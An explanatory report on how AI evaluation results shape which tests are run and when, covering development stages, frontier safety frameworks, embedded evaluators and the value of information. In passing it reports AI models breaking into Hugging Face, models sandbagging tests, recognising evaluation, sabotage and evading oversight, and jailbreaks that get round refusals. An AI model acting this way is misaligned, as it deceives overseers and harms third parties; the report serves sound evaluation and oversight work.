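# How AI evaluation results guide what is tested next, and when

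## What is tested, at which stage, and how results feed back

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model or system and the interpretation of its result. Developers run evaluations to find faults while building a model, and later to judge whether it is safe enough to release. Governments and independent evaluators run them to check developers' claims or to find out whether a product suits a particular job. The tests range from multiple-choice questions that software marks to long field studies of people using a system.

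Evaluators cannot run all of these on every model. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of talks among the testing institutes of nine countries and the European Union. It lists what to prioritise as an open question, since evaluators have limited money, people and time. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of risks for auditors, a comprehensive assessment of one system typically covers ten to thirty kinds of risk. Even so, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that any evaluation covers only some of the ways harm can arise, and that evaluators do not test for failures no one has thought of.

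The model also changes during testing. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots from different points in training, some with safety training and some without, as well as the final release candidate. A result for one snapshot may not hold for the next, so evaluators have to choose when to run a test as well as which test to run.

### Six stages, with GPT-6 Astra as the example

A model goes through six stages: planning, pre-training, post-training, internal use, release, and use after release. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is a convenient example because the company published dated accounts of what it found in testing and what it did next.

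At the planning stage there is no model to test, so evaluators can only examine the case for building one. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) places the question of whether an AI component would bring a net benefit over the status quo at this stage. Evaluators can also study the economic effects of comparable technologies, as Weidinger and colleagues suggest. Almost every decision is still open, including whether to build the system at all. For Astra, a major decision was how large to make the training run. Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, Astra came from the company's biggest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do the computing). OpenAI had to commit that hardware before anyone could test Astra.

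In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. At this stage, evaluators can inspect the data, the filters that clean it and the first saved copies of the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the evidence an auditor would want: confirmation that the filters removed known kinds of harmful content, and snapshots of the model at set checkpoints. The decisions still open are whether the data are fit for use and whether to continue the training run.

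Post-training teaches the raw model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and use tools. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer rewards good attempts at a task. Tests of realistic work start to be useful at this stage. On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that recent internal evaluations and expert assessments had left the company unable to rule out "critical" cyber capability. Critical is a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework at which the company has committed to act. OpenAI could still decide how to continue training, what safeguards to add and how much more to test. It chose to slow Astra's development and scale up testing and security, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

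Internal use begins when a developer's own staff start using the model. By this stage, evaluators have real tasks to draw on. For Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats internal use as a source of risk in its own right. The paper followed an incident in July in which other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The developer still has to decide which employees may use the model, which tools and networks it can reach, and whether to move towards release.

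At release, evaluators can test the finished candidate along with its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reported that additional evaluations had led the company to place Astra at the Critical level. The remaining decisions were mostly about access, and OpenAI opened the model first to a limited set of organisations and restricted its strongest cyber functions.

The public starts using a model only after release, so no earlier stage can test how they use it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that tests before release rest on assumptions about how people will behave. After release, developers can compare two versions of a product on live users, and outsiders can report incidents. The developer can still update, restrict or withdraw the model. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026)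 reports that OpenAI conceded its cyber limits on Astra would block some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses. OpenAI can only estimate how much before release.

Other authors divide the sequence differently. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes three phases and warns against treating them as a rigid order. That warning seems right, because IDinsight, a research organisation that works on development programmes, found in *How AI evaluation works in practice* that teams may be learning how users behave while the underlying model is still changing.

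### Capabilities, propensities, impacts and opportunities

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. Evaluators therefore need elicitation, the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that bring out a model's full ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from NAAIMES's government institutes, warns that evaluators can badly underestimate a model without it. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold by whether a model with suitable tools and access could discover previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction.

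A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI's tests of whether Astra stays within its authorised scope are one example. A model's propensities do not always match its capabilities. A model might be able to break into a network but almost never try unless asked, while a much weaker model might constantly overstep its permissions but do little damage. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) summarises a preprint's argument that capabilities and propensities both concern behaviour under varying conditions, and that current tests fail to identify which conditions drive the behaviour.

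An impact evaluation measures the good or harm a system does to people and institutions when it is in use. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation to illustrate how this differs from testing capability. A capability test can show that a model produces false statements. Finding out whether readers believe them takes a study of people, because belief depends on who the readers are and how the product labels the statements. An impact evaluation would study whether trust in shared media falls as a result, which also depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. "Human uplift" studies fall between capability tests and impact evaluations. They compare people who do a task with a model's help against people who have only, say, an internet search.

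Most of the examples so far concern harm, but evaluators also test opportunities, the benefits a system might bring. These tests can measure capability, whether the model can do useful work, or impact, whether anyone ends up better off. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes an employee of the trading firm Jane Street who reports top results on the firm's internal coding benchmarks and code that needs less rework before production. A customer's remark on a seller's page is weak evidence, though it does concern the benefits of using the model. Organisations with small budgets may need a minimum standard rather than a full testing programme. Experts at a meeting of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, favoured "minimum viable evaluations", a basic standard of data collection and analysis for each level of testing.

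### Testing a model and testing a system

A model is the trained core. A system is the product people use, which combines the model with whatever its builders put around it, such as document search, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools for taking action. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) traces one fault through several settings. A general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact. The same fault can lead a customer-service chatbot to invent a refund policy, or a more autonomous product to process the wrong refund.

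Results for a model therefore transfer only partly to a system, and they can overstate or understate the system's risk. A filter may block an output that caused alarm in the model test, while a new tool may give the system capabilities that the model alone lacked. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that modern systems often contain several models in a larger pipeline, so no single model's score describes the whole system. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that one correct output proves nothing about an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, because an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score is good.

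Evaluators can test a model early and use the results for many products, but they cannot test a system until the product exists, and must repeat the tests for each new product. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods concentrated on the model and left a gap in testing its interactions with people, institutions and other AI systems. By early 2026, the government institutes agreed that evaluators should test systems but had not agreed how.

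### Two feedback loops

Evaluation results feed back in two ways. In the model loop, developers find a weakness in the model, change the training or the safeguards, and test again. In the test-plan loop, evaluators use a result to change what they test next, how hard they test it, or how soon they retest it.

A single finding can change both the safeguards and the test plan. In earlier testing periods, OpenAI found jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), strengthened Astra's safeguards, and added the jailbreaks to its tests to check that they no longer worked. A model's resistance to known jailbreaks is poor evidence that it will resist unknown ones, which is presumably why OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks. An inconclusive result also changed the test plan between 7 August and 1 September by prompting more evaluations, which led to the Critical designation.

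A more deliberate version of the test-plan loop comes from Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. They ask how much testing European regulators can fairly demand, and take as their case a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit flaws in open-source software. Three existing evaluations bear on it:

- HonestCyberEval is cheap. It shows the model the segments of code that contain planted flaws.
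- BountyBench comes closer to the working conditions of security experts and covers a wider range of tasks, but takes more effort to set up.
- CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of real flaws and appears to cost the most.

A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval as a screening test, a cheap test used to decide whether to run a more expensive one. If a model fails even when given the flawed code, it will probably fail against real targets too, so testing can stop. Success shows much less because the task is artificially easy, so the regulator would then run BountyBench or CyberGym.

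The logic is appealing, but it depends heavily on elicitation. A failure is evidence of inability only if the evaluators drew out what the model could do, and a badly chosen prompt can make a capable model fail. Mougan and colleagues present the sequence as a simplified example and did not test it, so they give no error rate for the screening step.

Evaluation results can also guide testing after release. Singapore AISI suggests using pre-deployment results to decide how often evaluators reassess a system and which events should prompt a closer look.

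### Keeping development and assurance apart

Repeatedly using a benchmark to choose changes to a model makes the benchmark a less reliable measure of that model. Suppose a team runs the same benchmark every week and keeps whatever changes raise the score. Some of those changes improve the model, but others only suit the quirks of the benchmark, and the team cannot easily tell which is which. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

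Weidinger and colleagues respond by separating two uses of testing. Developers use development evaluations to improve the model. Assurance evaluations are for judging whether the model is safe enough, and they work only if developers cannot see or reconstruct them. The group wants different people to run the two kinds, and cautions that an evaluation written to inform a release decision sometimes becomes a development target. Conflicts of interest over money and reputation are a further reason for the split. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* names them among the main problems when companies assess their own models.

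El Filali and Bedar somewhat disagree. They want teams to start with small, imperfect tests and develop these into the suites that later support deployment decisions and serve as evidence of compliance. They worry that teams without early tests find out about faults from user complaints and failures in live products. That is a good reason to test early, but a test that developers have tuned against for months is not independent evidence. Developers can get both early feedback and independent evidence by keeping some tests in reserve. However, this requires a second set of tests, and its results reach developers in too little detail to guide repairs.

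### Early influence against late knowledge

Collingridge's dilemma comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. As Weidinger and colleagues apply it to AI, a later evaluation gives fuller and more accurate information but has less power to change the direction of development. They also cite a rule from safety engineering that the cost of fixing a hazard tends to rise exponentially over a system's life.

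Astra fits the pattern fairly well. The evidence for the Critical designation came when the model already existed, and OpenAI's remaining choices were about safeguards, pace and access. Tests on the training data or on a small early model would have left OpenAI more choices, but would have provided much less evidence about what the finished model could do.

The dilemma is less severe for software because developers can update a model after release, at some cost. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test at several points in a model's life, including after deployment. That is sensible, but it leaves open how much testing to do at each point. The dilemma gives the direction of the trade-off but not its size, so an evaluator with funds for two rounds of testing cannot use it to decide when to run them.

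### What would count as efficient

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (June 2025) suggests that a "strong feedback loop" on evaluations of models and systems could focus testing on what is "most appropriate and efficient to evaluate" at each stage of development and deployment. Microsoft published it alongside case studies of eight other industries, but reports no trial in which such a loop was used to choose tests, and does not define "efficient".

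Mougan and colleagues weigh an evaluation's informational value against its burden, including the staff, computing and time it requires and any disruption to the developer's business. They acknowledge that no single metric captures informational value. One way to judge it is to ask what the information is for. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to settle first which decision a test will inform and what result would change the next step, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

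From here on, efficiency means better decisions per unit of testing cost, with missed harms counted against the plan. A plan that halves the testing bill is less efficient if the test it drops would have caught a harm that outweighs the saving. Needless restrictions also count against a plan, because blocking useful work on the basis of a misleading result is a bad decision. Missed harms are hard to count because some, as Weidinger and colleagues note, are difficult to trace even in hindsight. Any tally that leaves these out will favour plans that test too little.

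## Written rules and surveys: how tests are chosen and timed now

Most of the public evidence on how developers choose tests comes from the developers' own documents. The largest AI companies have each published a frontier AI safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company will look for and describes roughly when it will look and what it will do if it finds them. A framework is good evidence of what a company intends but weaker evidence of what it actually tests. It cannot show that the company chose its tests well, because that would require a record of the harms the tests caught and missed.

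### The Frontier Model Forum's sequence

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) is probably the clearest public account of how developers order their tests. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the report combines their practices without attributing them to individual companies. It covers only severe risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour.

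A developer may set a minimum for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and exempt models below it from assessment. This exemption does not cover specialised models, because one trained mainly on biological sequences can be small and still dangerous. Developers usually also exempt models they expect to stay well behind the frontier on broad reasoning tests.

The remaining models start with a relative capability assessment, which compares the new model with one the developer has already judged. The new model can pass by scoring below a model that was safe to release without special safeguards, or by scoring about the same as a model that needed safeguards, as long as it gets similar ones. The tests are mostly automated benchmarks. The Forum's examples include LAB-Bench, for practical biology research, and SWE-bench, for software engineering. Developers may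 begin with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if early scores come close to a level of concern.

If the new model beats every model tested before it, the developer has to decide whether to investigate further. The Forum suggests considering how close the model may be to a threshold and how well benchmark scores predict what it could do in the real world. A modest gain could carry the model over a nearby threshold, but it may not matter if the threshold is so far away that even a large measurement error would leave the model well short. Many developers also decide in advance that a certain rise in scores or length of time will trigger a fuller assessment, however distant the threshold seems. When in doubt, they may do the fuller assessment, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an extra test.

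The next step is a bottleneck assessment. A bottleneck is a lack of skill or knowledge that experts believe keeps an attacker from causing severe harm. For example, if novices fail to make biological weapons mainly because they cannot do the laboratory work, the developer tests whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. The evidence comes from benchmarks, red-teaming (experts acting as attackers) and sometimes controlled trials with people. Developers often test a version of the model with most of its refusals removed, since a determined attacker might remove them too. Human experts' performance can set the pass mark. If a novice with the model still does much worse than an expert, the developer can infer that the bottleneck remains.

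A model that gets past every bottleneck the experts can name may go on to a threat simulation, which plays out a large part of an attack from start to finish. For biological attacks, this can be a human uplift study in which novices attempt a safe stand-in for the main steps. For cyberattacks, the model might have to find and exploit new flaws in a test environment without human guidance. The developer can also skip the simulation and add safeguards as a precaution, which may be sensible if it would want them whatever the result.

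Threat simulations come closest to measuring the risk itself, but they give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. A small trial can also miss a real effect. The Frontier Model Forum describes these studies as extremely resource intensive and suggests running them periodically, instead of for every release, to gauge the risk from models in general.

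The sequence saves effort by ending testing early for some models, so the main worry is that it ends too soon for a dangerous one. The first comparison assumes that dangerous ability rises with general ability. The Forum accepts that this assumption can fail, because two models may score alike on general tests while one has improved in a narrow area that matters for weapons. It relies on experts to notice, and wants them to look at new kinds of ability even when a model's overall scores are unremarkable. Bottleneck tests can also mislead. The experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, better tools may appear a few months later, or an attacker may combine two models that each fail alone. The Forum reports no error rates for any step, so readers cannot tell how many dangerous models the sequence would miss.

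In practice the order is looser than this. Developers may run different kinds of test in parallel, or run a study with human participants early to check whether a supposed bottleneck really is one. Later results can also change earlier tests. For example, a threat simulation can show what score on a bottleneck test goes with real danger, and the developer can then reset the pass mark. The test-plan loop is most useful in this case, because one expensive study improves a cheaper test that the developer will run many times. How much a further test is worth at each step is a question for decision theory.

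### How long the tests take, and what brings them forward

A relative capability assessment takes days. A bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the model, and longer if early findings need investigation or outside experts. The Frontier Model Forum gives no duration for a threat simulation. This omission matters because a threat simulation is the slowest test, so a developer would have to start it earliest, but it depends on results that may arrive only a couple of weeks before a planned launch. Developers can reduce the time pressure by putting broad safeguards in place and continuing to test during a limited release.

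Developers can also look for warnings during training by repeating light, mostly automated measurements, which the Forum calls "leading indicators". One is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. If perplexity on virology papers falls faster than it did for the previous model, the new model may be learning more virology than expected. Perplexity is useful early on because it changes smoothly and works before the model can follow the instructions in an ordinary benchmark. Some developers are also trying tests that give partial credit, so that progress on a hard task shows up before the model can finish it.

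A jump in an indicator may prompt the developer to investigate immediately. If fuller tests confirm the concern, the developer can tighten security for the rest of the training run or restrict who uses the model internally. An unexpectedly low score can also justify more testing, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose. If progress is smooth and predictable, the developer can keep to its normal schedule.

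It is less clear how far to trust that reassurance. According to the Forum, nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world ability, and it is difficult to extrapolate from early snapshots to the finished model. A developer can see when a model departs from the pattern of earlier models. The indicators are therefore reasonable for detecting sudden jumps, but poor for detecting a dangerous ability that grows gradually or that none of them measures.

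The Forum names three factors that should affect timing:

- **The kind of risk.** Misuse by people with few resources mostly requires a widely available model, so tests for it can wait until close to release. Autonomous or deceptive behaviour can cause trouble inside the company. So can a capability that would be valuable to a sophisticated attacker who steals the model. Those need earlier tests.
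- **The size of the capability jump.** A large, rapid improvement may bring abilities that no earlier model had, so it calls for earlier and more thorough testing than a small step. Developers who scale up in small, planned increments get fewer surprises.
- **How easily the developer can reverse a deployment.** If it can change or withdraw a model quickly, it can gather some of its evidence from early use. This works for harms that build up gradually and does little for one that is sudden and severe.

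These factors are sensible, but the Forum does not rank them or turn them into a schedule, so two careful developers could read the same guidance and choose different test dates. For example, a developer might release a small update to a coding agent and be able to withdraw the update within minutes. The small change and easy withdrawal both suggest light, late testing, while the agent's autonomy suggests early testing.

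### What the companies and the EU require

Anthropic has been moving away from fixed triggers for testing in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It required a comprehensive assessment once a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model to have one. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computing. A model also needed an assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation, up from three months in the policy's first version (2023).

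Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, saying it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic commits to publish every three to six months, alongside a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are not hard commitments (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi, 2026) that the policy drops the effective-compute checkpoints. Anthropic still assesses capabilities when it releases a model. It must also explain how a new model changes the latest Risk Report, either at release or within 30 days of realising that an internal model requires such an explanation.

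The policy also changed what Anthropic looks for. Mowshowitz lists radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations among the areas it dropped. It dropped autonomy as well, because Anthropic now assumes that its models have it. A new category covers models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, particularly inside AI companies. Anthropic can still be testing an area that it removed from the policy. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes outside organisations testing pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, which a reader of the policy alone would not learn.

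Mowshowitz mainly objects to the discretion the new policy gives Anthropic. The policy asks for a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He also notes that three to six months is a long time when a company releases a model every two months. The update requirement partly addresses this, and he softened his view of the reports after taking it into account. He also reports a defence from Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, that a Risk Report is more likely to be candid if it cannot block a release.

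There is a case for the change, because effective compute was only a rough guide to when a model might have become dangerous, and regular reports can include evidence about safeguards and behaviour that a compute trigger leaves out. The drawback is greatest during training, when a model may become far more capable between two reports without being released. A compute trigger would require a test at a known point in the training run, whereas under the 30-day rule someone must first notice that the model has changed the risks.

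The new rules have kept changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. It also covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment, so the policy applies to more than release. Frequent revision makes sense if evaluators are learning quickly, but it also makes it harder to tell a year later whether a company tested when it had promised to.

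The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more explicit about how a risk gets onto the list. OpenAI tracks a category if the harm is plausible, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The harm must also be measurable, so that evaluators can build tests that track it closely. Three categories met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put others, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and autonomous replication, into a group for further research.

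Measurability is a practical criterion because a company cannot set a useful threshold for something it cannot measure. It is also a worrying one, because under these rules a severe risk with no good test gets weaker obligations than an equally severe risk with one. This difference may last until someone funds the research needed to develop a test.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers models the company plans to release and internal agents that represent a substantial advance in capability. Automated "scalable evaluations" come first, then slower "deep dives", which can involve outside experts, check whether a model has really crossed a threshold. This sequence is similar to the Forum's but has fewer steps.

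Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. Its timing rule relies on early-warning tests, each with an alert threshold low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. The threshold must therefore be further below the critical level if tests are six months apart than if they are monthly. In 2024 the company aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It later dropped those numbers in favour of regular testing and extra attention to exceptional jumps, much as Anthropic has done.

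An alert threshold is better than an interval alone because it ties the timing of tests to their results. But setting one well requires forecasting how fast the capability will grow, which the Frontier Model Forum says developers cannot yet do reliably.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to putting the timing of tests into law. A company can sign the Code to show that it complies with the EU AI Act, and must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The Code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four named risks (CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and to look for others.

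The Code calls for a full assessment before a model goes on the EU market, and for lighter tests at trigger points that companies define and justify in their frameworks. A trigger point can be an amount of time or training compute, a stage of development, wider user access, or new "affordances", such as tools that let the model act. The lighter tests can be fully automated and do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations.

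This division of labour is sensible and covers changes that Anthropic's old compute trigger would have missed. For example, a finished model that gains access to a company's email system needs to be reassessed even though its training compute has not changed. However, the Code lets each company decide how far apart to space the triggers. A regulator can ask a company to justify its spacing, but no one has published data showing whether testing after a doubling of compute, say, works better than testing after a quadrupling.

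According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they handle internal deployments, and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to write down fewer specific triggers, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

### Testing during training and internal use

In 2026 the debate shifted towards the period before release. OpenAI proposed in September that training runs should have safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Companies had mostly discussed them as a condition for deploying a model. Because the model does not yet exist when a training run begins, the safety case would have to be based on earlier models, small trial runs and the controls around the training environment, and someone would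 have to revisit it as results came in. If it also specified which result would undermine it, it could also serve as a test plan.

Outside evaluators have been moving in the same direction. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, they often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has three objections to this. Some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before release. Many risks depend on both the model and the company's procedures, including whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

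Apollo adds that tests of the final version could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here, since it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself. Its point about timing is still hard to dispute, because a test run after an incident cannot prevent it.

Before October, an outside reviewer could already see a good deal of unpublished material. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, reviewed one part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and passages missing from the report's public version. A reviewer with this access can find weak reasoning, but mostly comments on evidence that the company has already chosen to collect.

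On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

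Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the first level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report. Evaluators at the second level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they can dispute in public. METR is at the third level, which has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

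These terms came out of a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over this as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies reasonably worry about trade secrets, but details of how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and evidence about the model's risks. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

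The main advantage for choosing tests is that an embedded team can follow up on a strange result while the model is still in training. An outside group with two weeks before release has to guess in advance which tests will matter. The terms Reuters describes cover what METR can see and say, but don't give it the power to require a test or halt a run. The arrangement is only just beginning, so there is no evidence yet on whether embedded evaluators choose better tests than Anthropic's own staff.

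Anthropic has expanded its offline monitoring, which checks records of models' past actions, to cover most internal use of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Offline monitoring can pick up behaviour that no one thought to test for, and evaluators can then write a test for it.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

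Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, made the most detailed attempt to score these policies. Their December 2025 study marked twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, giving quotations and reasons for each of the 780 judgements. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

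The group also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve. This "peer ceiling" was 54% overall, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that combined the best practices of all the companies would score lowest on risk analysis and evaluation, at only 39%. This area covers how much risk a company will accept and how it turns that limit into measurable thresholds. Copying one another would help companies more with governance, where they could improve a great deal because at least one of them already does most of what the criteria ask. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, whereas risk analysis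 for frontier AI may need methods that people are still developing.

The most troubling result for the choice of tests is that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. Their frameworks start from set categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. A company can spend years using each result to improve the next test within those categories without finding a danger outside them.

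One of the criteria, scored from documents, covers how often a company evaluates its models. A promise to test every three months is a clearer commitment than a promise to test "as appropriate", and an outsider can check whether the company kept it. But nobody can tell from a policy's wording whether three months is a good interval, and a company with no written schedule might still test every week.

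Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score the presence of commitments and not their quality, that the commitments may not match what companies do, and that scoring involves judgement. They also note that low scores are not surprising for a young industry measured against practices that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop. The ratings predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so the company's 34% score is for rules that no longer apply.

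The ratings are more persuasive on how much discretion companies keep. Most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" to major decisions, including whether to pause development, and several measure their risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear justification. A published change log, like the one in Anthropic's policy, helps outsiders spot this. The researchers consider the frameworks more useful to companies improving their own practices than to outsiders holding companies to account.

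### What gets tested and what gets left out

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations published after release, many by academics and nonprofits. They looked for coverage of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the labour behind content moderation. They also interviewed developers about their choices.

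Developers' own reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. They could not fill every gap, because only the developer knows what data it used, what the training cost and how it paid the people who labelled the data. In the interviews, developers said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or a regulation required them.

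That finding is better evidence of how companies choose tests than any framework. It suggests that a test's place in the plan depends partly on who is asking for the result. But developers may run tests without reporting the results, so the study measures what they disclose and is only indirect evidence of what they test.

*Bench-2-CoP* (2025), by Prandi and colleagues, compared public benchmarks with the list of capabilities and propensities in the EU's Code of Practice. The researchers used a language model to sort roughly 195,000 benchmark questions into the Code's categories. More than half of the relevant questions concerned models' tendency to make things up. The benchmarks contained no questions on several abilities central to a loss of control, including evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development.

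Counting questions exaggerates the gap. Thousands of short factual questions are easy to write, whereas one test of self-replication may involve a long task in a realistic computer environment. Developers and government institutes also keep many tests of dangerous capabilities private, partly so that models cannot learn the answers and partly because the questions themselves could be hazardous. Still, the study shows that running popular public benchmarks would not be enough for a company to show it had assessed the Code's main risks.

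Together, these studies show that public benchmarks provide little information about the most dangerous capabilities, and that developers' reports contain little about effects on society. Companies wrote their frameworks to address the dangerous capabilities, but there are no comparable rules for when a developer should check whether its product makes people better informed or gives some groups of users worse answers than others.

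The written rules cover opportunities even less. The Frontier Model Forum's sequence is limited to severe risks, and the criteria that Stelling and colleagues apply all concern risk management. Companies do test whether their models are useful, because customers will not pay for them otherwise, but those tests tend to measure capability rather than impact. It takes months to find out whether a tutoring system leaves pupils knowing more at the end of the year, and a developer has little reason to delay a release for that.

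Plans for such studies exist, mostly from people who work close to the users. In health, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, with the three phases described earlier, combines several methods because no single one can cover every stage from a working model to a benefit for patients. Its warning against a rigid order also applies here. If patients ignore a tool's advice, the evaluators may have to return to the design, and they could not have learned this from a higher score on medical questions.

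CIRCLE, a six-stage framework published in 2026, starts with the concerns of people where a system will be used and turns them into things evaluators can measure. It combines field tests, red-teaming and longer-term studies. For example, if nurses worry that an AI note-taker will give them more to check, a hospital might measure the time they spend on corrections before looking at the model's accuracy. The Forum works in the opposite order, starting with a general benchmark and involving human participants only if the model seems dangerous enough.

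The reversal makes sense because the plans have different purposes. A developer screening many models for rare catastrophes needs a first test that takes little time and effort to run. A hospital deciding whether to keep one product can start with its own staff, and would learn little about their working day from a general benchmark. Both plans are still proposals about how to choose tests, and neither includes a comparison with a simpler plan to show how much the extra structure helps.

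## Decision theory: what a further test is worth

Decision theory lets evaluators compare testing plans before running them. Its central idea is that a test is worth running only if the result could change a decision. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised the method in the 1960s, and Ronald Howard developed it in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the method back at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments.

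### The value of information

The value of information is how much a test result is expected to reduce the loss from a decision. "Expected" here means an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The formula is:

> net value of a test = expected loss of the best decision without the test − expected loss of the best decision with the test − cost of the test

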